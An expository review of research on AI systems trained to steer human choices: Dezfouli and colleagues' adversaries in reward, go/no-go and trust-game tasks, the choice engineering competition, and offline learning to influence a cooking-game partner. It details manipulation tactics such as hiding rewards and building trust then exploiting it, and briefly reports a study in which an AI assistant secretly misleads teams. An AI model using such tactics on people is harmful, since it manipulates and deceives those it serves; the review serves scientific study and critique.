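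The learner model has an easier task when it tracks a person than when it simulates one. For tracking, it needs only what Namazova and colleagues call predictive performance, because each real choice replaces the model's own and a wrong prediction can't distort the rest of the session. But the adversary learned its policy from sessions in which the model generated every choice, so the policy still reflects any errors the model made in them.

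The hardware requirements are modest. For the two-option task and the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues ran both networks on a server that exchanged choices and rewards with the participant's browser. The go/no-go trials follow one another too quickly for this exchange, so they converted the adversary to JavaScript and ran it in the browser.

### A check against a known learner

Nobody knows the true rule by which people learn, so nobody can say exactly where a model of them is wrong. When the learner is a program, the model is easy to compare with the true rule. Dezfouli and colleagues simulated 1,000 Q-learners with the parameters Dan and Loewenstein had used, fitted a network to the simulated choices, trained an adversary against the network, and then ran the adversary against the Q-learning algorithm itself.

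This adversary had no access to the Q-learning equation or its parameters, so it achieved the biases given earlier (73.8% against the network and 73.4% against the algorithm) using only what the network had learned from the records. The close match between the two figures suggests that picking the best of 162 candidates did not favour one that exploited errors in the network, at least in this easy case.

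Dan and Loewenstein's dynamic schedule achieved only 70% against the same kind of learner, even though they optimised it using the true equation. Not knowing the equation can't be an advantage, so their schedule must have been suboptimal. The adversary's higher score probably comes from more thorough training.

Dezfouli and colleagues plotted two of the simulated sessions to show how the adversary works. In the first half, it assigns a few rewards to the target and none to the other option, which keeps the chance of a target choice at around 70 to 80%. A few rewards are enough because, under the Q-learning equation, the other option's value can't rise without rewards, so the target's value only has to stay somewhat above it. The adversary then has to assign all 25 of the other option's rewards in the second half, an average of one every two trials. It places them on trials where the learner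 is more likely than not to pick the target. It also rewards the target more often, to offset the rewards that the learner finds on the other option.

Identical learners are unusually easy to copy, though, so the check can't show how good a copy the human-fitted network is.

### Pitting each adversary against the wrong learner

Both adversaries lost most of their effect when Dezfouli and colleagues tested each against the other's opponent. Both opponents were fitted networks, according to the paper's supplement, so the test involved neither the original Q-learning algorithm nor any people.

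| Adversary trained against | Bias against the network fitted to Q-learners | Bias against the network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Network fitted to people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Against the human-fitted network, the adversary trained on Q-learners scored 8.1 points above the 50% baseline, about 31% of the 26.4 points gained by the adversary trained on that network. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained on the network gained 5.2 points, 22% of the 23.8 gained by the adversary trained on Q-learners. Some of what each adversary learned therefore works on both kinds of learner. For example, placing the other option's rewards on trials when the learner is unlikely to pick it should help against almost anyone who learns from rewards. But most of the effect depended on habits specific to one kind of learner.

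The 55.2% is also about what Dan and Loewenstein's primacy rule of thumb achieved against simulated Q-learners, with no training at all.

The swap probably handicapped the adversaries in two ways. The network fitted to people has ten cells and the one fitted to Q-learners has five, so an adversary built for one can't take the other's internal state as input. Each adversary presumably kept using its own learner model to track the opponent's choices, as it would with a real participant. If so, its strategy was designed for a different learner, and its predictions of the opponent's next choice were also wrong more often. We can't tell from the swap how much each problem contributed, but a designer who fits the wrong learner would face both.

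The swap gives only indirect evidence about people. The 58.1% figure is the human-fitted network's prediction of how people would respond to an adversary trained on Q-learners, and that network had already overestimated the effect of the adversary trained against it. Dezfouli and colleagues tested participants only with the adversary trained on the human-fitted network, so they have no direct measure of how people respond to the one trained on Q-learners.

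## Three experiments with real participants

Dezfouli and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play against the trained adversaries and analyzed data from 660 of them. Everyone received $0.40 for taking part, plus one cent for each reward found in the two-option task or each unit earned in the trust game. The go/no-go task had no bonus, so mistakes did not affect pay.

| Task and goal of the adversary | People tested | Result | Compared with |
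|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option task: get people to pick the target | 157 | Bias of 70% | 50%, meaning no preference |
| Go/no-go task: cause errors | 139 | 11.7 errors in 350 trials | 9.5 errors among 770 people who saw the shapes in random order |
| Trust game: earn as much as possible | 209 | Higher earnings for the adversary | A partner that repaid at random (232 people) and the fairness-seeking adversary |
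| Trust game: equalise earnings | 155 | Smaller gap between the players | The random partner and the earnings-maximising adversary |

None of these results is likely to be due to chance (P < 0.001 for each). Dezfouli and colleagues report only one adversary per goal, which they had chosen in simulation, so the figures don't come from picking the best of several attempts on people. But the comparisons in the last column vary a lot in quality, and some don't rule out explanations other than skilful steering.

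### Steering choices between two options

The learner model for this task came from the records of 484 people. Only 400 people took part in Dan and Loewenstein's evenly split practice sessions, so some of the 484 presumably played the uneven version.

Participants picked the target on an average of 70 of the 100 trials, compared with 76.4 for the learner model against the same adversary. Measured from an even split of 50, the adversary's effect on people was 20 points, about three quarters of the 26.4 points in simulation.

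The winning program in the choice engineering competition gives a rough idea of how precise the 70% is. The effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report for its 69.8% bias implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between participants. If the 157 people varied as much, their average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so random variation between people can't explain either the 20-point lead over an even split or the 6.4-point shortfall from the simulation.

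People can differ widely around an average of 70%. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used four-unit networks to analyse steering in the two-option and go/no-go tasks, and classed 36% of people as resistant. Those people had been close to indifferent beforehand.

#### Early rewards, then fewer

To look for the adversary's tactics, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the learner model again and plotted two of the sessions. In one, the adversary opens with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. The records used to train the learner model contained few, if any, such openings, but the model predicted that people would settle on the target, and the human result suggests that the prediction was roughly right.

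The adversary then makes the target's rewards less frequent, a tactic that psychologists call partial reinforcement. The toy Q-learner with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 3$ still favours the target with half the rewards. If it keeps picking the target and gets a reward every time, the target's value climbs towards 1, and the chance of another target pick climbs towards 95%. If only every second pick is rewarded, the value ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, and the chance swings between 73% and 88%, averaging about 81%.

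Doubling the rewards, from every second trial to every trial, raises the chance of picking the target by only 14 or 15 percentage points. With a reward on every trial, the budget of 25 lasts for 25 trials and produces roughly 11 more target picks than a coin toss would. With a reward on every second trial, it lasts for 50 trials and produces roughly 15 more. Spacing out the rewards helped more against the network fitted to people, because it hardly changed that network's chance of picking the target.

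When the learner model switches to the other option, the adversary briefly makes the target's rewards more frequent again. This leads the model to choose the target again, and the adversary can then return to less frequent rewards.

#### Rewards that nobody sees

The adversary assigns the other option's 25 rewards to trials on which the learner model is unlikely to pick that option. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the rewards.

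If someone has a 20% chance of picking the other option on every trial, the designer can't hide that option's rewards by choosing which trials to put them on. On average, the person finds $25 \times 0.20 = 5$ of them in about 20 tries, so the option seems to give a reward a quarter of the time, which is correct.

Now suppose the chance of picking the option is 5% on 75 of the trials and 65% on the other 25. The person still picks it about 20 times, since $75 \times 0.05 + 25 \times 0.65 = 20$. But a designer who can tell the two kinds of trial apart will put all 25 rewards on trials with a 5% chance. The person then finds only $25 \times 0.05 = 1.25$ of them on average, so the option seems to give a reward about 6% of the time. If the picks are independent, about 28% of these people will never find a reward on it, compared with 0.4% of people whose chance is always 20%.

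Both people in this example have the same overall bias, 80%, but only the second person's preference rises and falls in a way the designer can predict with an accurate learner model.

The second simulated session contains a clear example of this tactic. After trying the other option and finding no reward, the learner model usually went back to the target on the next trial. The adversary placed a reward on the other option for exactly that trial, and the model missed it because it had returned to the target.

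Plain Q-learning doesn't behave this way. If the other option's value is already 0, an unrewarded pick leaves it at 0, so the learner is no less likely to pick it again on the next trial. An adversary that relies on the learner leaving immediately would therefore hide fewer rewards from a Q-learner. This probably explains part of the poor transfer between the two adversaries.

These plots show only two simulated sessions. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues provide some evidence that real people also miss rewards placed this way. Their program saved many of the other option's rewards for moments when participants seemed committed to the target, and the difference between the rewards found on the two options averaged 49% of the total found. With random timing, the 70:30 split in choices alone would have produced a difference of about 40%, so the timing made people miss more rewards than they would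 have missed just by favouring the target.

#### The missing control group

Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with a fixed value of 50%, not with a control group playing a neutral schedule. People may have habits unrelated to rewards, so their choices might not split evenly without steering, though 50% is a natural guess for two options with equal rewards. The options were squares on the left and right of the screen. If the target was always on the same side, any general preference for that side would count as steering. Dezfouli and colleagues fixed the target before the experiment, giving the left square as an example, and don't say whether they varied it between participants.

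Such a habit could explain the whole effect only if people favoured one side by 70 to 30 when the rewards gave them no reason to, which is implausible. A preference of a few percentage points is quite possible, though, and would change the estimate of how much the adversary achieved. Researchers could measure this preference directly with a control group that had random schedules and the same target side, or estimate it roughly from the practice sessions.

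The task also gave people little reason to resist. Someone who picks at random earns about 25 cents in bonuses, whatever the schedule. Among Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' participants, those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average and the rest found 24.6, a difference of 3.4 cents. People could reasonably decide that such a small loss wasn't worth much thought, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have searched more carefully with a day's wages at stake.

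### Causing errors by changing the order

The go/no-go task measures how well people can hold back a response that has become routine. Participants press the space bar for the common shape (an orange circle, for example) and do nothing for the rare one, which appears on 35 of the 350 trials. (The paper mistakenly swaps the two shapes in one place, where it says that exactly 90% of trials should be no-go.) Pressing for the rare shape and failing to press for the common one both count as errors.

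People averaged 9.5 errors with a random order and 11.7 with the adversary's order. The error rate rose from 2.7% of trials to 3.3%, an increase of about a quarter from a very low base.

#### Why the rare shape comes late

In the random-order records, people pressed wrongly for the rare shape more often as the session went on, so the adversary moved some of the rare shapes towards the end. It didn't put them all there, and Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this is because people would then have to stay alert for only a short stretch.

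A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose the chance that a participant wrongly presses for a rare shape rises steadily from 15% at the start to 35% at the end. Spreading the 35 rare shapes evenly gives an average chance of 25%, or 8.75 expected errors. If the adversary instead makes the shape steadily more frequent, from almost never at the start to twice the usual rate at the end, the average chance rises to 28.3% and the expected errors to 9.9.

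Putting all 35 at the end would give about 12 errors if the chance of a mistake stayed at 35%. But 35 rare shapes in a row would soon stop feeling rare, and people would lose the habit of pressing. If this halved the chance of a mistake, the total would fall to about 6, which is worse for the adversary than an even spread. The learner model lets the adversary look for a compromise without knowing in advance how quickly people adjust.

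A person who had seen the records could have written a schedule with somewhat more rare shapes in the second half. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test such a schedule, so the result doesn't show that the adversary needed anything more subtle. The adversary may have found a better order than a simple rule would give, but we can't tell from the comparison with random order.

#### Who was in the two groups

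Unlike the two-option task, this experiment compared two groups of people, but Dezfouli and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. The comparison group was the 770 people whose data they used to fit the learner model, so it played before the adversary existed. The 139 people in the other group played later. Mechanical Turk workers recruited at different times may differ in how carefully they work, and the difference of 2.2 errors between the groups is small enough for this to matter.

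Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a bare task. That is a fair point about the difficulty of the problem. But a statistically significant difference in a comparison of 909 people shows only that the two groups probably differ by more than chance would produce, not that the order of the shapes caused the difference.

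Dezfouli and colleagues also excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors. A limit of about this size makes sense because someone who pressed the space bar on every trial without looking would make exactly 35 errors. The limit was the 75th percentile in the random-order group, so it apparently removed about a quarter of that group. They then applied the same limit to the people who faced the adversary.

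Excluding people for their errors is a problem because errors are also what the experiment measures. If the adversary's order pushed some people from 28 errors to 33, the analysis dropped the people on whom it worked best, and the true effect is larger than 2.2 errors. The exclusions could also have exaggerated the effect if the two groups contained different shares of careless workers. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report how many people they excluded from the adversary's group, so we can't tell from the published averages which way the exclusions changed the result. Excluding people by their behaviour in a short practice block, before the adversary could influence them, would have avoided the problem.

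### Building trust and spending it

In the trust game, the human participant was always the investor, with 20 units to send or keep in each of the ten rounds. The partner, called the trustee, received triple the amount sent and chose how much to repay. Investors benefit from sending everything to a generous trustee and nothing to a selfish one, but they only learn which kind they have from the repayments.

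The learner model came from data on 232 people who played with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. (The paper calls this trustee the random investor, which must be a mistake because the investors were human.) Participants generally invested more when the trustee had returned a larger share in the previous round.

#### The adversary that maximises its earnings

This adversary starts with high repayments and then cuts them sharply. It returns the largest share when the investor has sent very little. In the early rounds, it may return as much as 75% of the tripled amount if the investment is only about 20% of the endowment. In the last round it returns nothing, because there are no later investments to influence.

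The trustee repays small investments most generously because it can recover the cost more easily. When an investor sends 4 units, the trustee receives 12, and a repayment of 75% costs it 9. Each extra unit the investor sends later is worth 3 to a trustee that keeps everything, so the repayment pays for itself if it attracts 3 more units over all the remaining rounds. When an investor sends the full 20 units, the same percentage costs the trustee 45, which would take 15 extra units to recover. But the investor is already sending the maximum, so the repayment can only prevent a fall in later investments.

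This opening doesn't require a neural network, since psychologists already program computer trustees by hand to begin generously. In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, both the friendly and the selfish trustee return the whole investment in the first two rounds to establish trust. After that, the selfish one starts returning less than it received from the investor. Training the adversary adds a way to choose how much to return, for how long, and to which investors.

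The earnings-maximizing adversary earned significantly more from its 209 investors than the random trustee or the fairness-seeking adversary did from theirs. However, the random trustee is a weak opponent because it gives back, on average, half of what it receives. If people invest 10 units per round, it receives 30 and keeps an average of 15. A trustee that always returned 25% would keep 22.5 of the 30, and it would still earn more than the random trustee as long as investments stayed above about 6.7 units.

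A trustee could therefore earn more than the random one without building trust, perhaps just by returning less. The adversary's repayments do look like trust-building followed by exploitation, and judging from the records, early generosity should help. But Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test a trustee that returned a fixed, low share to real investors, so we don't know how much of the adversary's income came from its timing.

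#### The adversary that seeks fairness

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the other trustee to equalise the two players' total earnings because they wanted to show that the method can also serve cooperative goals.

Let $I$ be the investment in a round and $\rho$ the share of the tripled amount that the trustee returns. The investor ends the round with $20 - I + 3I\rho$, and the trustee with $3I(1-\rho)$. The two are equal when

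$$\rho = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{10}{3I}$$

| Investment | Amount the trustee receives | Share to return for equal earnings | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0% | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 33% | 20 |
| 15 | 45 | 44% | 25 |
| 20 | 60 | 50% | 30 |

For investments below 5 units, the formula gives a negative share because the investor keeps so much that the trustee earns less than the investor even if it returns nothing. Equal earnings therefore require larger investments, and the adversary encourages these in the early rounds by making high repayments to people who have invested little. Later, its repayments depend more on the amount invested. When people send around 10 units, it returns about 30%, close to the figure in the table.

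The trustee can repay only in steps of 25%, so it often needs several rounds to make the two players' earnings equal. If the investor puts in 10 units, a 25% repayment leaves the trustee 5 units ahead, and a 50% repayment leaves the investor 10 units ahead. Over three such rounds, two repayments of 25% and one of 50% give both players the same total.

The 155 people who played with this adversary increased their investments over the rounds (the paper says "repayments" here, but only the trustee makes those). The gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with the random trustee or the earnings-maximising adversary. This is the study's best evidence that the same method can be used for a goal many people would approve of.

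The adversary may not have needed to influence anyone to come close to equality. A trustee that applied the formula in every round could do so without any model of human choice, as long as the investor sent at least 5 units. The adversary's advantage over this rule would come mainly from how it treats people who invest less, but Dezfouli and colleagues don't compare the two.

Under the fairness objective, the adversary's score depends only on the gap between the two players' earnings, so ten rounds in which both earn 15 units score as well as ten rounds in which both earn 30. Investors benefited because larger investments make equal earnings easier to reach. If small investments had been easier to balance, the same objective would have rewarded the adversary for discouraging people from investing.

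#### Reading the statistics and the stakes

Dezfouli and colleagues report using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for all the comparisons in the trust game. That test is for paired measurements, such as the same person before and after a treatment, but the groups here consist of 232, 209 and 155 different people. The researchers probably used the rank-sum test, which is meant for separate groups, as they did in the go/no-go experiment, and wrote the wrong name. They have published the anonymised data, so anyone can check.

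Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation, as in the two-option task. Dezfouli and colleagues again suggest that the people who supplied the records may have differed from those tested. The people in the records had also played with a trustee whose repayments followed no plan, so they had little chance to see a trustee be generous for several rounds and then stop paying. As a result, there was little data for the learner model to use in predicting how people would react to such a betrayal.

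The trust game had the highest stakes of the three tasks. An investor who never sent anything would keep 200 units, worth $2.00, and one who sent everything to a trustee that never repaid would lose it all. This sum is small, but it is five times the participation fee, so people who met the earnings-maximising adversary had a reason to protect themselves. They could also see every repayment, whereas people in the two-option task never saw the rewards they missed.

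Dezfouli and colleagues do not report asking participants whether they had noticed anything odd. People in the trust game may well have realised that the trustee was exploiting them but had too few rounds left to respond. Participants in the other two tasks seem more likely to have noticed nothing, but this is a guess based on how little they could see.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a replication of any of the three experiments with new participants. The closest evidence for the two-option task is the data from the choice engineering competition, which show that a different program can produce a similar bias in different people. They don't test whether another team that fitted its own learner model and trained its own adversary would get 70% again. The go/no-go task and the trust game lack even this kind of evidence. Replication matters most for the go/no-go result,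 because the effect is small and the two groups were recruited in separate rounds.

The adversaries had finished learning before the participants in these experiments arrived, and the one in the go/no-go task didn't use their responses at all. The press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, went further than the experiments did. In it, Dezfouli called the implications "potentially quite staggering", and the release describes a machine that gained insights from participants' responses as they played and then targeted their weaknesses.

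*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) replaces the human participants with language models in both the two-option task and the trust game, so its results can't confirm anything about people.

The closest later experiment with human participants is *Learning to Lie* (2025), in which teams of three people answer trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant secretly tries to lower the team's score. It decides when to mislead the team using a model of how their trust changes, based on which earlier answers were right or wrong. *Learning to Lie* tests one model based on earlier literature and another learned from data.

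The task and the kind of influence are different here, but this experiment includes a comparison with teams whose assistant did not attack, which the two-option experiment lacked. Teams scored lower per round under either attack than under no attack, and *Learning to Lie* reports a statistically significant effect for the attack that used the model learned from data (p < 0.01).

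## Hand-designed and model-based reward schedules compared

Dezfouli and colleagues compared their adversary's 70% with an even split, which doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. The choice engineering competition is the best available comparison, because its entrants designed rewards for the same two-option task under the same 25-reward rule. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, and two 2025 papers drew opposite conclusions from the results. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that designing rewards with mathematical models works best. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues reply, in effect, that their own entry produced the largest bias and that they had based it on a psychological hunch.

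### Finding the best entry

Under the rules of the Choice Engineering Competition, the static and dynamic contests had separate winners, and a procedure called successive rejects determined how many people would play each entry. The procedure tests every entry on the same number of people and drops the one with the lowest average bias, then tests the remaining entries on more people, dropping the lowest each time until one is left. For example, with four entries and 400 people, the standard formula drops one entry after 63 people have played it and another after 84, and gives the two finalists 126 people each.

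The degrees of freedom in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' tests imply that 601 people played the leading static schedule. The two leading dynamic programs, which were versions of the same design, had 131 players each. The procedure would produce equal numbers if those two versions were the last ones left in the dynamic contest.

Successive rejects is good at finding a winner but less good at measuring its lead. An entry that does badly at first through bad luck may be eliminated before data from more participants can correct its average, whereas one that survives early bad luck collects more data. The measured gaps between the winners and the entries dropped early are therefore probably slightly too large.

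### A model that looks for patterns

The winning static schedule came from a model called CATIE, according to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the organisers' paper. It can only have been the most effective schedule in the static contest, although the release calls it the most effective overall. Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev of the Technion in Israel designed the model. Its name stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration, four tendencies that can each influence a choice. Trend means following a recent rise or fall in payoffs, inertia means repeating the previous choice, and exploration means trying an option whatever its record.

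The contingent average is the part of the model that differs most from Q-learning. It takes the last few outcomes, finds earlier points in the session that followed the same outcomes, and averages the rewards each option gave next. Suppose the target gives a reward on every second trial, starting with trial 2, and a learner has picked it every time. The table compares the toy Q-learner ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 3$) with a contingent average that uses only the last outcome.

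| | Trial 5 (target pays nothing) | Trial 6 (target pays) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner's chance of picking the target | 87% | 72% |
| Payoff that the contingent average predicts for the target | 0 | 1 |

The Q-learner values the target most just after a reward, when the target is about to go unrewarded. The contingent average has learned the pattern by trial 5, because the one earlier trial that followed a reward was unrewarded.

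*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) gives evidence that people's reactions to rewards are closer to the second kind. When a risky option pays off, which it rarely does, people are fairly likely to choose it again on the next trial. The chance drops to its lowest point on the trial after that, climbs for about 15 trials, and then falls again. Q-learning can't produce this wave because it makes the effect of a reward strongest on the next choice and weaker after that.

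Plonsky and Erev explain their results by people's effort to discover patterns, their tendency to change what they are doing after a surprise, and the hot stove effect. In the hot stove effect, a bad experience with an option makes people avoid it, so they don't find out when it has improved. An adversary in the two-option task relies on this effect whenever it hides rewards on the option people have stopped trying.

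A designer can use a model like this to build a static schedule. They run many simulated players through a candidate schedule, record the players' average bias, move some of the rewards, and keep the changes that raise the bias. Moving a single reward to a different trial gives 3,750 variants of any schedule to simulate.

The CATIE-based schedule significantly outperformed the schedules based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone, according to Hebrew University. This reverses the order in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, where the learners followed Q-learning, so CATIE was apparently the better guide to people's choices. This is consistent with Plonsky and Erev's earlier finding that CATIE, their model, fit data from the 2010 Technion Prediction Tournament better than the leading alternatives.

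The lead over intuition looks much smaller when we compare individual entries. Judging by the confidence intervals that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report, the top static schedule reached about 65%. *Behind RaCaS*, a team member's account of their work, says that the team's own best static schedule reached roughly 64%, which was not statistically significantly different from the winner. If about 600 people played each schedule and varied as much as the participants in the dynamic contest, a one-point gap is no larger than its standard error.

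Both reports can be correct if the organisers compared CATIE with the intuition-based schedules as a group, since a weak group can include one strong entry. The group average is more useful for deciding whether an ordinary designer should use a model, but the best entry is better evidence of whether intuition can match a model at all, and it came very close to doing so.

### A pattern as carrot and stick

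The team based their static schedule on familiar ideas. They put many of the target's rewards early and hid the other option's rewards just after rewards on the target, when they expected people to stay with the option that had just rewarded them. Several colleagues who tried these schedules in the lab said they had worked out the logic. The team began to suspect that people enjoy feeling they understand a pattern, and built their dynamic program around that idea.

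RaCaS stands for Regularity as Carrot and Stick. The carrot is a sequence of rewards on the target that people can learn to predict. The rewards come less often as the session goes on, then more often again towards the end.

| Stage | Trials | Rewards on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–11 | Every second pick |
| 1 | 12–25 | Every third pick |
| 2 | 26–40 | Every fourth pick |
| 3 | 41–60 | Every fifth pick |
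| 4 | 61–80 | Every fourth pick |
| 5 | 81–100 | Every third pick |

The penalty for picking the other option is that the sequence stops, and it starts again only once the participant has gone back to the target for a while. Without this rule, someone who had learned that every fifth pick was rewarded could explore during the four trials in between without losing any rewards. If ten picks in a row go unrewarded, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw the participant back to the target. By the rules in the table, a person who never left the target would collect all 25 of its rewards by around trial 87, though the code handles many special cases.

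RaCaS places rewards on the other option in only two situations. It does so on trials where the target is also due to pay, when a person who has learned the pattern has most reason to pick the target, and at the end of the session, when the program has to use up any that remain. The static schedule instead placed these rewards just after a payoff, when the toy Q-learner is most likely to stay with the target. The team had therefore changed its mind about when people are least likely to choose the other option.

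The two versions of RaCaS achieved biases of 70.4% and 69.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together they averaged 69.8% across 262 people, higher than any other entry in either contest. The average bias was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split (Cohen's $d$ = 1.16).

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare this with a meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues (2022), which put the average effect size of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. The two numbers are hard to compare because each competition participant made 100 choices, and averaging them removes much of the randomness in a single choice. A single choice between two options has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so a shift of 20 points is an effect size of about 0.4. That is still ten times the average for nudges, but each choice in the competition had one cent at stake.

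#### Does the regularity do the work?

RaCaS rewards the target often at first and less often later, hides the other option's rewards, and makes the target's rewards regular. The competition tested these tactics only together. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained also used the first two, and its training included no instruction to make rewards regular. Perhaps those two tactics would have been enough for RaCaS as well. Testing a version of RaCaS with the same average gap between rewards but irregular spacing would show how much the regularity contributes.

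Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that participants chose the target faster than the other option, and that the difference in speed was related to the strength of the bias. They take this as a sign that the pattern made people explore less. But people also respond faster when they repeat a choice than when they switch, whatever their reason for repeating it.

Even if the regularity matters, the reason is unclear. People may value being able to predict rewards, like the feeling of control, or simply dislike uncertainty. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data, and suggest asking future participants how much control they felt and whether they can reproduce the pattern.

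### What the participants lost

People who played against RaCaS found about 25.4 rewards on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 25 they would have found by tossing a coin.

People in the rest of the competition did better. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 30.6 rewards on average, and the others found 28.6, so the overall average must be between the two. RaCaS participants therefore earned at least three cents less each than the average for the other entries, a difference of more than a tenth of the bonus.

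Some of this loss does not depend on participants' choices. When both options carry a reward on the same trial, a participant can collect only one of them. If RaCaS paired all 25 rewards on one option with the 25 on the other, nobody could collect more than 25 in the session. With random timing, about 44 of the 100 trials have a reward on at least one option, so a participant could collect up to about 44.

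Among the people who faced RaCaS, those who split their choices almost evenly earned the most, averaging 28 rewards. Choosing at random also gives an even split but yields only 25 rewards, so a smaller bias alone doesn't explain their earnings. They must have switched at good moments. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point to the final trials, where rewards on the other option were often plentiful because the program had to use them up. Someone who discovered these rewards would both earn more and finish with a smaller bias.

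This suggests that participants lost earnings mainly because they stopped exploring. A person who favoured the target for 80 trials and then tried the other option would have lost little. The rules scored entries only on bias, so two equally successful programs could leave people with different earnings.

### A model, a hunch, or a reaction?

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein base their conclusion on the winning static entry, which came from a model. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues consider all the entries together, and the program that produced the highest bias was designed from a principle not expressed as an equation. On that reading, the competition is a reason not to rely only on formal models of reward learning.

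Ranking all the entries together, however, compares both how the schedules were designed and whether they react to the learner. RaCaS reacts to what each person does, while the CATIE-based schedule, the static winner, gives everyone the same rewards. The reported intervals put the two versions of RaCaS between 2 and 8 points ahead of the static winner, with a central estimate of about five. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, reacting to the learner added six points, which would account for RaCaS's whole lead. The real gain could be smaller or larger because the simulated learners weren't people, but the lead could be explained without assuming that intuition produced a better schedule than the model did.

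Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' own entries don't settle the question either. Their score rose from about 64% with their static schedule to 69.8% with RaCaS, but by then they had made two changes, reacting to participants and adopting the idea of regularity.

It is fairer to compare entries within the same contest. In the static contest, the best model-based schedule and the best intuitive schedule were about a point apart. The intuitive program won the dynamic contest, but we can learn little about models from that unless its rivals included a good program built on a good model. Such a program is much harder to make than a static schedule, because the designer has to find a response to every situation that might arise instead of a single list of rewards. A program built on a good model could easily lose because it was poorly trained.

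The two winners, CATIE and RaCaS, both assume that people look for patterns, although only CATIE is quantitative by Dan and Loewenstein's definition. Plain Q-learning doesn't include this assumption. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* had already proposed that people base choices on a few similar past experiences because this helps them exploit regularities. The competition may therefore be better evidence that people look for patterns than evidence for or against quantitative models.

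CATIE might explain why RaCaS works. A regular sequence contains few surprises, so it should reduce exploration if surprises prompt people to change their choices. The RaCaS code is public, so anyone who implements CATIE can test this by simulating the two together. If simulated players choose the target about 70% of the time, a quantitative model can account for the intuition behind RaCaS. A much lower figure would support Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' view that current models leave out something important.

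### Where the trained adversary fits in

The adversary is a dynamic program built on a model and trained at length, which puts it in the cell of the comparison that matters most here. The table lists it beside the competition entries.

| Design | Reacts to the person | People tested | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static schedule based on CATIE | No | 601 | About 65% |
| Best static schedule by the RaCaS team | No | Not given | About 64% |
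| RaCaS | Yes | 262 | 69.8% |
| Adversary trained on a fitted recurrent network | Yes | 157 | 70% |

If the results are taken at face value, model-based and hand-designed schedules tie in both halves of the table. Whether the schedule reacts to the person seems to matter more.

The figures for the adversary and RaCaS come from separate experiments. Even if the samples had been otherwise identical, random variation between participants would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 points on the difference, so either method could be three points better than the other. The two groups also signed up at different times, and any preference for one side of the screen could have raised one figure and lowered the other.

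For this task, there is no good evidence that training a network against another network steers people better than a rule that two doctoral students wrote by hand. The adversary's advantage is in how it was made. Shani-Narkiss and his co-designer needed an idea about human motivation, which they found partly by chance and refined in repeated pretests. Dezfouli and colleagues needed records of 484 people and a lot of computing time. They could also use the same procedure for go/no-go errors and the trust game, where a rule about regular rewards would have been of little use. For a new task, it might be easier to collect records than to find another good idea.

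#### A fair test

To rank the methods, researchers would have to assign people to them at random during the same period, use the same screen and pay, and vary which side is the target. They should also give every method the same number of people. Successive rejects would save money, but the aim here is to measure differences, not just to find a winner.

A test of the adversary against RaCaS alone would still leave open where any difference came from. Three further groups would help:

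- A program trained in the same way as the adversary, but against CATIE, would show whether fitting a network to human choices improves on a good hand-written model.
- A replay group, in which each person receives the exact sequence of rewards that the adversary gave to someone else, would show how much it gains by reacting.
- A group with random schedules would supply the control that the adversary's original test lacked.

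If people vary as much as they did with RaCaS, detecting a true difference of three points with 80% probability would take about 500 people per group. The five groups would need about 2,500 people in total, fewer than the competition tested. Paying them at the competition's rates would cost roughly $1,600, before the marketplace's fees. The researchers could record earnings in the same experiment to find out whether the adversary's participants also earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

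## Influencing a human partner from recorded play

Dezfouli and colleagues had to train their adversary on a simulated person, and RaCaS depended on its designers having a good idea about motivation. A program can also learn to influence people directly from recordings of how they behave. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tried this in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a cooking game in which a computer agent and a person work as a team.

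The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen laid out on a grid and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. To make a soup, they carry three onions or tomatoes to a pot, wait for it to cook, and put it on a plate. Players cannot send each other messages. At each step, they can only move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion.

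In the relevant tests, some soups earn double, such as those made only of tomatoes. The agent's training accounts for this bonus, but the person plays by the ordinary rules, under which all soups are worth the same. The agent therefore has to change what its partner does using only its own movements around the kitchen. Its task resembles the adversary's in the two-option game, but here both players share the score.

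### Values from a fixed set of recordings

Hong and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning. They recorded pairs of people playing together and split each recording into steps, each consisting of the situation $s$, the action $a$ that one player took, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. The other player's response is part of the change from $s$ to $s'$, so the method doesn't need a separate model of the partner. The designer can also rescore every delivery in the recordings by new rules to train agents for several goals from the same data.

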